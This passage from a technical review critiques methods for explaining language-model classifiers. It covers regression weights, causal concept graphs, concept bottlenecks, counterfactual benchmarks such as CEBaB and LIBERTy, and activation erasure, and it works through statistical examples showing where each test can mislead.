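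Hoffman also showed how the weights can mislead. In one example, the first piece of information correlates 0.4 with the judgments. The second is uncorrelated with the judgments but correlates 0.707 with the first. The regression gives them weights of 0.80 and −0.57. The second gets its weight because it cancels a part of the first that is unrelated to the judgments, and its weight would be the same even if the judge had never seen that second piece of information.

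He therefore recommended a different measure:

relative weight = (regression weight × correlation with the judgments) / R²

The relative weights in his example are 1 and 0, as one would hope.

A harder case is information that the judge ignores but that correlates with something the judge uses. In Hoffman's example, a judge estimates intelligence from school grades and ignores the father's IQ, which is also on the form. In the extreme case, where the father's IQ is related to the judgments only through the grades, its regression weight is zero, and so its relative weight is too.

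This safeguard works only if the regression uses the same grades that the judge saw. It fails for the restaurant reviews, where the food score contains errors that are absent from the model's own reading of the review. Hoffman's measure there assigns a relative weight of 0.76 to the plan to return and only 0.24 to the food.

Good predictions also don't establish that a model's weights are correct, because equal weights can predict as well as fitted ones. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes an attempt to predict how faculty would later rate graduate students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and an index of selectivity had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. The admissions committee's judgment had a correlation of 0.19, and weights fitted to half of the sample also did worse than equal ones.

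The formula can also have the wrong form. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyzed a much-studied set of clinicians' judgments in which earlier researchers had not detected nonlinearity. Models that included the spread of scores within a patient's profile fitted the judgments better than a weighted sum did.

### A causal graph of a language model's answers

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. A variable's parent set is all the variables with an arrow pointing to it. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to draw such a graph of how a language model classifies text, with arrows running from the text through a few concepts to the label.

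They studied three models: Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. The models diagnosed migraine, sinusitis or influenza from 1,448 invented patient descriptions, classified 2,096 film reviews as positive or negative, and chose the better of two answers to questions from Reddit. The method has four phases:

1. The model classifies every text, and its answers replace the dataset's labels.
2. The model proposes concepts that distinguish texts with different labels, then scores every text on each concept.
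3. The model rewrites the texts, one concept at a time, to create combinations of concepts that the original texts lack.
4. A program builds a causal graph from all the scores and labels.

A concept score in this method records which labels the concept supports in a given text. With three diagnoses, the score has eight possible values. For example, "fever" might be absent, fit only influenza, or fit both influenza and sinusitis. A concept stays on the list only if it supports some labels but not others in more than half of the texts when there are two labels, or more than a third when there are three. The final lists had four or five concepts.

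For the diagnoses, the three models produced nearly the same lists, which included fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity. These match the symptoms that the dataset's creators used to generate the descriptions. The lists for film reviews differed more. GPT-OSS listed recommendation, enjoyment, tone, audience engagement and overall quality, while Gemini's list included sincerity and focus.

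The rewriting phase produces "counterfactual chains". At each step, the program picks a concept and a random label. If the concept supports that label, the model must rewrite the text to remove that support. Otherwise, it must add support. For example, the model might remove the light sensitivity from "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light", because that symptom suggests migraine.

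The model then scores the new text. The program accepts it if the chosen concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed. If not, the model tries again, up to five more times. The next rewrite starts from the last accepted text. A chain goes through the list of concepts 11 times, so with five concepts, one original text can yield up to 55 new ones.

Judging answers required even more generated text, because the criteria depend on the question. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues built a separate graph for each question, starting from a single pair of answers.

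The last phase uses the σ-CG algorithm, which tests which variables remain statistically related once the values of others are known. It allows concepts to influence one another in a cycle. The method also requires that the label causes none of the other variables and that the text affects the label only through the listed concepts.

As the chains grew longer, the graphs for Gemini and Qwen stopped changing, while small differences remained for GPT-OSS. When a graph stops changing, more rewriting of the same kind probably wouldn't alter it, but the graph could still be wrong.

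### How well the parent sets predict

Nobody knows the true graph of a language model's classification, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues test their graphs by prediction. In each of ten rounds, they build a graph from 80 percent of the expanded data, fit a logistic regression that predicts the model's label from the label's parent set, and test it on the other 20 percent. They also fit and test a regression for every combination of concepts that doesn't contain the whole parent set, and average the results.

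The last column of the table shows how often the parent set was among the three most accurate combinations. By chance, it would be among them about 12 percent of the time.

| Model | Task | Parent set | Average alternative | Parent set in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | Diagnosis | 67% | 61% | 100% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | Film reviews | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | Judging answers | 79% | 74% | 57.5% |
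| GPT-OSS-20B | Diagnosis | 67% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Film reviews | 84% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Judging answers | 83% | 78% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | Diagnosis | 63% | 56% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | Film reviews | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | Judging answers | 64% | 62% | 64.4% |

The parent sets predict the model's label with 63 to 84 percent accuracy, which is 2 to 8 percentage points above the average alternative. Each concept's own parents predict it with 53 to 88 percent accuracy, 1 to 11 points above the average alternative.

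The last column is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's appendix that other combinations occasionally tie with the parent sets but never beat them. When GPT-OSS judged answers, for example, the parent set was outside the top three in 47 percent of cases.

### Sufficient predictors and parents

The argument for this test is that a variable's direct causes should make indirect ones redundant. For the final label, this is a theorem. If the graph is correct and has no cycles, every common cause is in it, and no arrow leaves the label, then

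P(label | all concepts) = P(label | parents)

Once we know the label's parents, the remaining concepts add no information about the label. So with a flexible enough label predictor, no other set of concepts can predict the label better than the parents do.

The reverse doesn't follow, because a sufficient set of predictors may include concepts that aren't parents. The set of true parents stays sufficient if we add an irrelevant concept or replace a parent with an exact duplicate.

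A cause missing from the list is the more serious problem. Suppose the restaurant list contains "plans to return" and several irrelevant concepts, but nothing about the food. "Plans to return" is then sufficient relative to that list, since no other listed concept improves the prediction. An algorithm that can represent the remaining relationship only as an arrow between listed variables will draw one from "plans to return" to the label, even though rewriting that part of a review would not change the label.

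Including food among the concepts doesn't solve the problem if the scores contain errors. If the food score is wrong 20 percent of the time, the plan to return still helps predict the label's probability after the food score is known, so both would look like direct causes of the label.

For a concept in the middle of the graph, the correct set of parents can fail the test. Suppose concept M has one parent, which matches it in 70 percent of texts, and one child (a concept that M influences), which matches it in 95 percent. The child predicts M better than the parent does, so the correct parent set fails. A graph with the arrow between M and the child reversed would count the child as a parent and do better on the test. The high accuracies for the concepts are therefore poor evidence that the arrows between concepts point the right way.

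### A comparison that favours larger sets

The average alternative is also easy to beat. Suppose there are five concepts and the label has three parents. Of the 27 non-empty combinations that don't contain all three parents, 15 have fewer than three concepts and only three have more than three. The full set of five is excluded because it contains the parents.

Suppose each of the five concepts matches the label in 70 percent of texts, with independent errors, and none of them influences it. One or two concepts predict the label correctly 70 percent of the time, and a majority vote of three or four is right 78.4 percent of the time. If we pick three concepts at random and call them parents, these false parents beat the 73.7 percent average of the 27 alternatives by 4.7 points. The parent sets in the study had about the same lead.

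The ranking is better evidence than the average. Three arbitrary concepts in this example would tie with 12 other combinations, so they would reach the top three only about 23 percent of the time. The parent sets in the study reached it in 50 to 100 percent of cases, so they are unusually good predictors.

However, we should expect this result, because σ-CG selects parents by their statistical dependence on the label, and the held-out texts come from the same expanded collection, where the same relationships hold. Any method that picks concepts for their predictive value should also beat the average combination, even if it makes no causal claim. A more informative test would compare the parents with the most predictive set of the same size and with the full list.

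Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also found that adding rewritten texts to the training data improved prediction. The test texts in that comparison had been rewritten in the same way, so prediction may have improved only because the training data became more similar to the test data.

### Scores that name the labels

The results are harder to interpret because a score for a symptom such as "light sensitivity" records both whether the symptom is present and which diagnoses the model thinks it supports. If four symptoms each have the value "fits migraine only", predicting "migraine" requires little more than counting. A good prediction then shows that the model's opinions about the separate symptoms agree with its overall diagnosis. Film-review concepts such as "overall quality" and "recommendation" come even closer to restating the label.

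The rewriting instructions strengthen this connection. The model has to make the fever more or less consistent with a named disease, without mentioning the disease in the text, rather than simply add or remove the fever. A rewrite that makes one symptom look more like migraine may also make the whole description look more like migraine, so the procedure itself can make the concept and the label change together.

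The model also gives its label and its concept scores in response to separate requests, so neither answer can cause the other. An arrow from "fever" to the diagnosis must stand for some internal state that affects both answers, but the method never examines the model's activations. The rewritten texts would be better suited to a causal claim about the text, since comparing each text before and after an edit shows whether the label changed. However, the graph-building phase pools the texts instead of comparing these pairs.

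### The labels that remain unpredicted

Even with scores that name the labels, the parent sets fail to predict 16 to 37 percent of them. The classifier ran at temperature zero, where a model always outputs its most probable answer, so randomness in the labels should explain very little of this. If the text affected the label only through the listed concepts, and the scores recorded those concepts perfectly, a flexible enough predictor would be right almost every time.

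Some of the shortfall may come from the logistic regression, which can't represent a rule such as "fever matters only if there is no facial pressure". Errors in the scores would lower accuracy too, and the rewritten texts may include many borderline cases. The remaining explanation is that the model responds to something outside the list, which would contradict the requirement built into the graph.

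When the model judges two answers, one such influence is their order, as in the earlier study of preferences. Swapping the answers changed the model's choice in more than 30 percent of cases. If the same is true of the expanded data, a predictor that ignores order would lose at least 15 percentage points of accuracy. The data include both orders for balance, but the graphs do not include position as a concept.

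The paper gives 33 percent as the baseline accuracy of guessing a diagnosis, which assumes that the three labels are equally common. But the models were told in the prompt to answer "influenza" when no condition stood out, so that label may be more common, and always guessing it may be right more than 33 percent of the time.

The paper lists three limitations. The models proposed concepts from small batches of texts, and the researchers ran this step only once because of its cost, so grouping the texts differently might have produced a different list. The tests examine only direct parents, not longer chains of influence. The same model also scores the concepts, writes the new texts and checks them, so its mistakes can accumulate. The researchers suggest human audits or comparisons between several models.

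The graphs differed between models even when the concepts were similar, which the paper interprets as a difference in reasoning. With only a single run, the graphs could also differ by chance. Ruling this out would require running the whole procedure several times on one model and showing that its graphs resemble one another more than they resemble those of other models.

### Different graphs with the same accuracy

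If accuracy could identify the right causal graph, a predictor with a wrong graph should be less accurate. Some of the datasets in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) make it possible to check this, because they come from simulations with a known graph. De Felice and colleagues aim to build a model whose predictions follow the causes in the world, not to explain an existing classifier.

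An ordinary concept bottleneck connects every concept directly to the label. De Felice and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer diagnosis computed from "smoker" and "cough". Both concepts help predict cancer, but a reader might wrongly conclude that suppressing the cough would reduce the risk.

Their model arranges the concepts in a causal graph and computes each one from its parents:

value of a concept = weight₁ × parent₁ + weight₂ × parent₂ + …

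The label is one of the variables in the graph. A neural network computes new weights for each input, and a separate network predicts the concepts that have no parents.

A search algorithm builds the graph from relationships it finds in the data, but leaves an arrow's direction open where it can't be determined from the data. A language model with access to relevant documents then chooses the direction or removes the connection. The model answers each question ten times, and its most frequent answer is used.

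The table covers the five simulated datasets. A connection counts as wrong if it is missing, extra or reversed, so there can be more wrong connections than true ones. The ordinary bottleneck is the version with a linear label predictor.

| Dataset | True connections | Wrong, ordinary bottleneck | Wrong, causal bottleneck | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 11 | 1 | 71.2% | 71.4% |
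| Sachs | 17 | 23 | 7 | 65.4% | 65.3% |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 18 | 67.1% | 66.4% |
| Alarm | 46 | 78 | 10 | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 117 | 22 | 72.2% | 74.1% |

The causal bottleneck has far fewer wrong connections, but on four of the five datasets the two models' accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. On the fifth, Hailfinder, they differ by about two points, roughly the uncertainty in each figure.

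De Felice and colleagues also gave their model the true graph. On the insurance data, the model was 66.4 percent accurate with both the true graph and the learned one, which had 18 wrong connections. They present the similar accuracies as evidence that the learned graph is good and the method robust. The result also means that mistakes in the graph hardly affect accuracy.

They attribute the robustness to the network that sets the weights, which can use information from the whole input to make up for a missing or misplaced connection in the graph. They also prove that the model can approximate any relationship between input and label, regardless of the graph. A model this flexible can be accurate with almost any arrangement of connections.

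The causal graph does matter when someone changes a concept. De Felice and colleagues added two invented labels to photographs of faces. A person was "qualified" if they were attractive or wore both heavy makeup and lipstick, and "should be hired" if they were qualified and had a pointy nose. Attractiveness could therefore affect hiring only through qualification. When they held "qualified" fixed, changing "attractive" had no effect on the causal bottleneck's hiring prediction. In the ordinary linear bottleneck, the same change had an effect of 21.9 percentage points, because "attractive" kept its own direct connection to the label.

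## What do interventions show that an accuracy cannot?

An accuracy is computed from texts, activations and scores as they are. In an intervention, researchers change the text, the model's activations, or the scores inside a concept bottleneck, and measure how the output responds. This can separate a concept that influences the label from one that only varies with it, but each result supports a causal claim only about the place where they intervened. Interventions can also fail, mostly because it is hard to change one concept without changing anything else.

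### Rewriting one concept in the text

The most direct test is to write a second version of a text that differs in one concept and give both versions to the classifier. Abraham and colleagues built the CEBaB restaurant reviews for this purpose. As far as they knew, it was the first large benchmark of this kind for language models to use natural text. The effect of a change on one review is

individual effect = output on the rewritten review − output on the original review

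The classifier outputs a probability for each label, so the effect is a list of changes in those probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives the lobster review probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15 for one to five stars. When the review describes a friendly waiter instead of a rude one, the probabilities are 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.60. The effect is −0.02, −0.06, −0.22, −0.15 and +0.45, which raises the expected rating by 0.85 stars. Averaging these effects over many reviews gives the concept's average effect on the classifier.

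Abraham and colleagues used these measured effects to check the effects that explanation methods predict without seeing the rewrite. A method's error is the average distance between the predicted and measured effects. They used three distance measures because a method can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong.

The simplest explanation method compares the classifier's average output on texts with and without the concept. Its estimates can be misleading when concepts are confounded. The earlier model that responds only to food might label 80 percent of the reviews that praise the service positive, and 30 percent of the others. If half of the reviews praise the service, service predicts the model's label with 75 percent accuracy. The method's estimate is then that praise for the service raises the chance of a positive label by 50 percentage points, although editing the comments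 about service would not change the model's labels.

Abraham and colleagues compared the methods with a baseline that replaces the rewritten review with a similar real one. In place of the version with the friendly waiter, it uses another real review that praises the food, decor and service and doesn't mention the noise, then subtracts the two outputs. This is a crude substitute, because the other review may describe a different dish or complain about the bill. Most of the explanation methods still did not beat the baseline. Four of the six methods used the network's weights or required changes to its training, so access to the inside of a model evidently doesn't guarantee a good estimate of a concept's effect.

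A rewrite shows that the changed words affect the model's answer, but those words may carry more than one concept. Adding a complaint about the waiter also makes a review longer and probably angrier. Researchers can use CEBaB's human scores to find pairs in which the food score changed along with the service score, but not to find changes in properties that nobody scored, such as length.

A placebo rewrite would help measure the effect of rewording itself. A writer rewords the review as heavily as before but keeps the opinion of the service the same. If the real rewrite lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.20 on average and the placebo lowers it by 0.05, rewording alone may account for a quarter of the apparent effect.

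### Texts written from a known causal graph

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, point out further limits of CEBaB. The reviews are short and simple, the four concepts do not influence one another, and a person's rewrite is only a guess at what the reviewer would have written if the evening had gone differently. They instead generate texts from a process they have fully specified.

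They first draw a causal graph of the concepts and give each concept an equation that computes its value from its parents and a random number. A language model then writes a text that expresses these values. To make the texts varied and realistic, it also receives a template based on a real text and a description of an imaginary author. To produce a counterfactual, a program does the following:

1. Set one concept to a new value.
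2. Recompute every concept further down the graph, with the same random numbers as before.
3. Have the language model write the text again from the new values, with the same template, the same author and no randomness in its choice of words.

The second step makes the measured effect different from CEBaB's. Suppose the graph for job applications has an arrow from education to work experience. Changing a candidate's education then also changes their experience, and the effect on the classifier reflects both changes. A CEBaB crowdworker would change the education but keep the experience the same. Either effect is reasonable to measure, but the two can differ in size and even in sign, so a researcher has to say which one an explanation should match.

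Toker and colleagues built three datasets, on detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence, and used them to test explanations of five models. They scored explanations by the distance between predicted and measured effects, and also introduced order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons across labels, texts and pairs of changes in which an explanation ranks the two changes correctly. If changing the food raises the probability of "positive" by 0.6 and changing the service raises it by 0.3, an explanation that rates them 5 and 2 has the right order, although its numbers are on another scale. Order-faithfulness can therefore be used to score methods that output an importance rating instead of a predicted effect.

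The best methods overall again used matching. They look for an existing text that has the new concept value and otherwise resembles the original, with resemblance measured by the activations of a model fine-tuned on the same dataset. Toker and colleagues still find substantial room for improvement.

Because the effects in the simulated world are known, they can also be compared with each classifier's reactions. Fine-tuned models reproduced the effects in the data. Some large general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, hardly reacted to demographic concepts such as a candidate's race, possibly because their developers had trained them not to. If race influences who counts as qualified in the simulation, a model that hardly reacts to race loses accuracy on the true labels. Many people would approve of the model's behavior, but someone who saw only the accuracy could mistake it for a lack of skill.

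The counterfactuals are exact only relative to the generating process. Changing one value in the instructions can lead a language model to reword sentences unrelated to the concept, and the definition counts any resulting change in the output as part of the concept's effect. Toker and colleagues call the counterfactuals "silver" instead of "gold" because the texts and the process behind them are synthetic. A classifier may react differently to CVs written by people.

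### Erasing a concept from the activations

A text edit treats the classifier as a closed box. To find out whether the model uses its own internal record of a concept, a researcher lets the model read the original text, removes the concept from a hidden state, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. The simplest version removes whatever part of the hidden state h lies along the concept's direction v:

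new hidden state = h − (h · v) / (v · v) × v

In the earlier example with two-number hidden states, the "service" direction was (2, 1), and a new review with hidden state (2, 2) scored 6. The formula subtracts 6/5 times the direction and leaves (−0.4, 0.8), which scores 0. Removing one direction is often not enough in a real model, because a new probe can find the concept again in what is left, so the program repeats the probing and removal until a linear probe does no better than guessing.

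*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured how much this affected its predictions. An ordinary probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with the property's importance for the task, so ranking properties by probe accuracy would not have shown which ones BERT relied on.

Erasure can mislead in two ways, as the small example shows. First, it can damage other information. Suppose the direction for food is (1, 0). Erasing service then changes the review's food score from 2 to −0.4, although the researcher meant to remove only the service information. This happens whenever two directions are not at right angles, and concepts that occur together in the training texts often have overlapping directions. If the label changes, the altered food score may be the cause.

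Erasure can also produce activations that no text would cause. The four reviews behind the "service" direction scored 9, 7, 4 and 2, and the two without a complaint averaged 3. A score of 0 is therefore outside the reviews' range and doesn't mean "no complaint". The way later layers respond to such a state may be poor evidence of how they treat real reviews. Abraham and colleagues also warn that interventions on hidden states tend to create implausible ones unless researchers control them carefully. Moving the score to 3 instead is a milder edit and gives the hidden state (0.8, 1.4). Researchers can also remove random directions of similar size to check whether an effect is specific to the concept. If these removals produce the same effect, it isn't.

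### The same concepts, scored on recovery and on removal

Recovery accuracy is the share of the model's labels that stay the same when a hidden state is rebuilt from its concepts. It measures how well the concepts predict the labels, whereas removing one concept at a time is an intervention. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) used both to score the same concept sets, for seven language models and four datasets covering news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment.

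They rebuild the hidden state twice, once from all the concepts and once with concept j set to zero, and compare the model's outputs. The label-flip rate is the share of texts on which the two labels differ. The total variation distance measures the change in the probabilities:

total variation distance = ½ × sum over labels of |probability with concept j − probability without it|

If removing a concept changes the probabilities of three labels from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance between the old and new probabilities is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2, and the label stays the same. If two probabilities change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the label flips, but the distance is only 0.02. The flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many texts are close to the boundary between labels.

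Both measures also depend on which texts enter the average. Suppose a concept is active in 50 of 1,000 texts, and removing it flips the label in 20 of them. The flip rate is 2 percent over all texts and 40 percent over the texts where the concept is active. The first rate measures the concept's effect across the dataset, and the second measures its effect when it is present. Le Bail and colleagues report the second so that concepts don't score low just because they are rare.

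Each method in the table extracted 20 concepts per model and dataset, and the figures are averages over the four datasets. ICA, a standard statistical method, splits the activations into independent components. ConceptSHAP looks for directions that together preserve the classifier's accuracy. HI-Concept does the same but also aims for directions whose removal changes the output. ClassifSAE, proposed by Le Bail and colleagues, trains a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that has to reproduce the model's labels from the selected features.

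| Method | BERT: labels recovered | BERT: labels flipped | Llama 3.1 8B: labels recovered | Llama 3.1 8B: labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 93.6% | 3.7% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 89.2% | 2.4% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 98.3% | 7.3% |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 88.9% | 16.0% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 96.4% | 17.6% |

We evidently can't predict from recovery accuracy what will happen when a single concept is removed. For BERT, the methods ICA and HI-Concept recover almost the same share of labels, but removing one of HI-Concept's concepts flips twelve times as many labels as removing one of ICA's. On the news articles alone, the flip rates were 0.6 percent for ICA and 53 percent for HI-Concept. For Llama, the plain autoencoder recovers the fewest labels but has the second-highest flip rate. The most extreme case is ConceptSHAP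 on film reviews, where 20 concepts recovered 99.4 percent of DeBERTa's labels and the measured flip rate was 0.00 percent.

The flip rate can be low even when the model uses the information. ICA's components are active on every text, so the evidence for a label can be spread over all 20, and the other 19 make up for any one that is missing.

HI-Concept had the highest flip rate on six of the seven models, as expected of a method that trains for a high flip rate. That training also updates a small network that rebuilds the hidden state from the concepts, and this network may learn to produce a very different hidden state whenever a concept is missing. Some of the flips may therefore reflect how this network behaves rather than how BERT does. All the figures come from a single random seed, so small differences between methods mean little.

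A large effect also doesn't make a concept easy to name. Le Bail and colleagues measured how much more similar in meaning texts that activate the same concept are than random pairs from the dataset. On BERT, texts sharing a concept were 0.45 standard deviations more similar than average for ClassifSAE and only 0.18 for HI-Concept. They conclude that current methods have to trade off the effect of their concepts against their clarity.

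### Testing the concepts a model names in its own explanation

A language model can also explain its label in words, but the concepts in that explanation may not have influenced the label. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they did by erasing concepts. A model classifies a news article or a contract clause and then explains its answer. A second model lists the concepts in the explanation, choosing from the concept sets that came with CT-CBM.

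For each concept, they compute a direction as a difference of averages. They subtract a growing fraction λ of it from the hidden state at the last token, in every layer where a probe detects the concept reasonably well, and fit a line to the probability of the label the model had chosen:

probability of the chosen label = β₀ + β₁ × λ

If the probability falls in a straight line from 0.90 with no erasure to 0.60 at full strength, β₁ is −0.30. Slopes that could easily be due to chance count as zero. An explanation's faithfulness is the share of its concepts that pass the test. The table gives the average for texts that the model classified correctly.

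| Model | News articles | Contract clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.6% | 94.8% |

Bhan and colleagues included only texts whose concepts a linear probe could detect in at least one layer. In five of the eight cases, between a quarter and a half of these detectable concepts failed the test on average, even though the model had cited them as reasons. This is the same gap that Elazar and colleagues found, but in larger models and with concepts from the task itself.

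Erasing a concept that supports the label should give a negative slope, but the definition counts positive scores as important, so Bhan and colleagues presumably reverse the sign without mentioning it. The concepts counted as failing in these figures may then include some whose removal made the label more probable, as well as some with no clear effect.

The edit can also overshoot, because it subtracts the same amount from every text's hidden state regardless of how strongly the concept is present. Subtracting the full direction (2, 1) from the hidden state (2, 2) leaves (0, 1), with a score of 1, which is again lower than the score of any of the four reviews. A change in probability at full strength may partly result from the unusual hidden state, and a line fitted over the whole range of strengths would include that effect.

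### An intervention that never reaches the model

Some tests use the language of interventions without changing the model at all. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, extracted features from one layer of GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, while it processed questions from three reasoning benchmarks. They then fitted a graph in which each of the 64 most frequently active features is a weighted sum of others. To test the graph, they removed features with many outgoing arrows and compared the effect with that of removing random features:

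score = average of (effect of removing a chosen feature / effect of removing a random feature)

The graph's choices scored 5.65 on average and random choices 1.03. Choosing the features with the highest activation gave 2.48.

The effect in this formula is the change that the fitted graph predicts in other features when one feature is set to zero. Each neighbour changes by the feature's strength times the weight of the arrow, so the calculation uses only recorded activations and fitted weights, and GPT-2 never runs with a feature removed. The features also come from the same layer, so none is computed from another, and an arrow between two of them can't be a step in the model's processing.

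The comparison with random features is also uneven, because many features have no outgoing arrows and the graph predicts no effect when they are removed. Meherab and colleagues set a small minimum for the divisor to avoid dividing by nearly zero, and they cap each ratio at 10. If half of the ratios were capped and the other half were 1, the score would be 5.5, close to the reported one. They suggest drawing the random features only from those with at least one outgoing arrow. A test of the causal claim would also have to set the features to zero inside GPT-2 and run the layers above. Even that test would concern the model's reasoning features and not a classifier's label, which the study didn't examine.

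### Removing scores inside a bottleneck

In a built-in bottleneck, changing a score is easy and its effect on the label is exact. A person can correct a score that looks wrong, as in the tests on X-rays and birds, or set a score to zero to see how much the label depends on it.

Ranjbar and colleagues did the second with their gated concept adapters. For each label, they rate a score's support as

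support = weight of the layer × value of the score × weight of the score in the label predictor

They set the scores with the most support to zero, recompute the output, and compare the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random scores. On the emotion task, they zero the ten scores with the most support. The table gives the average fall in the label's probability. The last task is to fill in a missing verb. The formula above doesn't apply to it, so they estimate the support from the slope of the output.

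| Task | Most supportive scores removed | Random scores removed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions in online comments | 0.283 | 0.001 |
| News topics | 0.396 | 0.001 |
| Toxic comments | 0.347 | 0.003 |
| Missing verb | 0.316 | 0.004 |

For the missing verb, the removal changed the predicted word in 36.1 percent of cases, compared with 3.0 percent for random scores. These results show that the predictions depend on a small part of the bottleneck. But Ranjbar and colleagues say the gap doesn't prove that each score is a clean concept or that they have found the complete causal path.

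Much of the gap follows from the arithmetic of a label predictor. The lobster review had contributions of +1.8 for food, −1.0 for service, +0.9 for ambiance and 0 for noise, which gave a probability of 0.85. Removing the most supportive score, food, lowers the sum to −0.1 and the probability to 0.48, a fall of 0.37. Removing one score at random lowers the probability by 0.11 on average. We could calculate both falls from the weights without an experiment, and renaming the columns would not change them.

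Removing random scores is also an easy baseline to beat when most scores are close to zero. In the toxicity model, only about 22 scores per comment, out of a much larger set, were above 0.1, so random removal mostly deletes scores that contribute little. Removing random active scores would be a stricter test.

The control models confirm that the gap does not measure meaning. On the emotion task, Ranjbar and colleagues trained a version with a single bottleneck layer and none of the training objectives meant to keep the scores few and distinct. Removing its most supportive scores lowered the probability by 0.488, more than in any other version. Removing them was bound to be disruptive because all the evidence had to pass through that one narrow layer.

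To test whether a score is named correctly, a researcher has to edit the text and watch the score. If "service" is the right name, making the waiter friendly should raise that score and leave the food score unchanged. Ranjbar and colleagues intervened on both the scores and the text. They froze the toxicity model and learned a multiplier for each score to make the output less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. They then replaced the group named in a comment with another and measured how much the model's toxicity output changed, before its conversion to a probability. The average change fell from 0.448 to 0.236, while the F1 for toxicity fell from 0.708 to 0.698. The text edits showed that adjusting the scores had worked, without relying on the scores' names being correct.

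### When removing a concept changes nothing

Suppose a model stores "good food" in two separate directions, and its upper layers output "positive" if either one is active. Removing just one direction never changes a label, because the other is still there. Someone who removed only one direction at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the food determines every label.

Le Bail and colleagues found something similar in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on the news articles. They assigned each feature to the topic on which it was most active, then removed a growing share of a topic's features, starting with the strongest. With the plain sparse autoencoder, removing the first features lowered the classifier's accuracy less than with the other methods. Once all of a topic's features were gone, accuracy had fallen about as much as with ClassifSAE. The plain autoencoder's features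 overlapped so much that the remaining ones had compensated for those already removed.

Removing groups of concepts is therefore a necessary check on any small effect, but twenty concepts have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, too many to test them all. Sorting features by topic is a reasonable shortcut, though it would miss a backup that belongs to another topic. A backup can also lie outside the features. Bhan and colleagues edit only the last token, so a layer they don't edit can copy the concept back from the hidden states of earlier words.

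Rewriting the text is less prone to this weakness, since changing the opinion of the food changes what every pathway receives. The two kinds of intervention are therefore most useful together. If rewriting the opinion flips the label but erasing the "food" direction doesn't, the model probably has a second pathway, or the direction misses part of the concept. If only the erasure flips the label, it has probably damaged something else.
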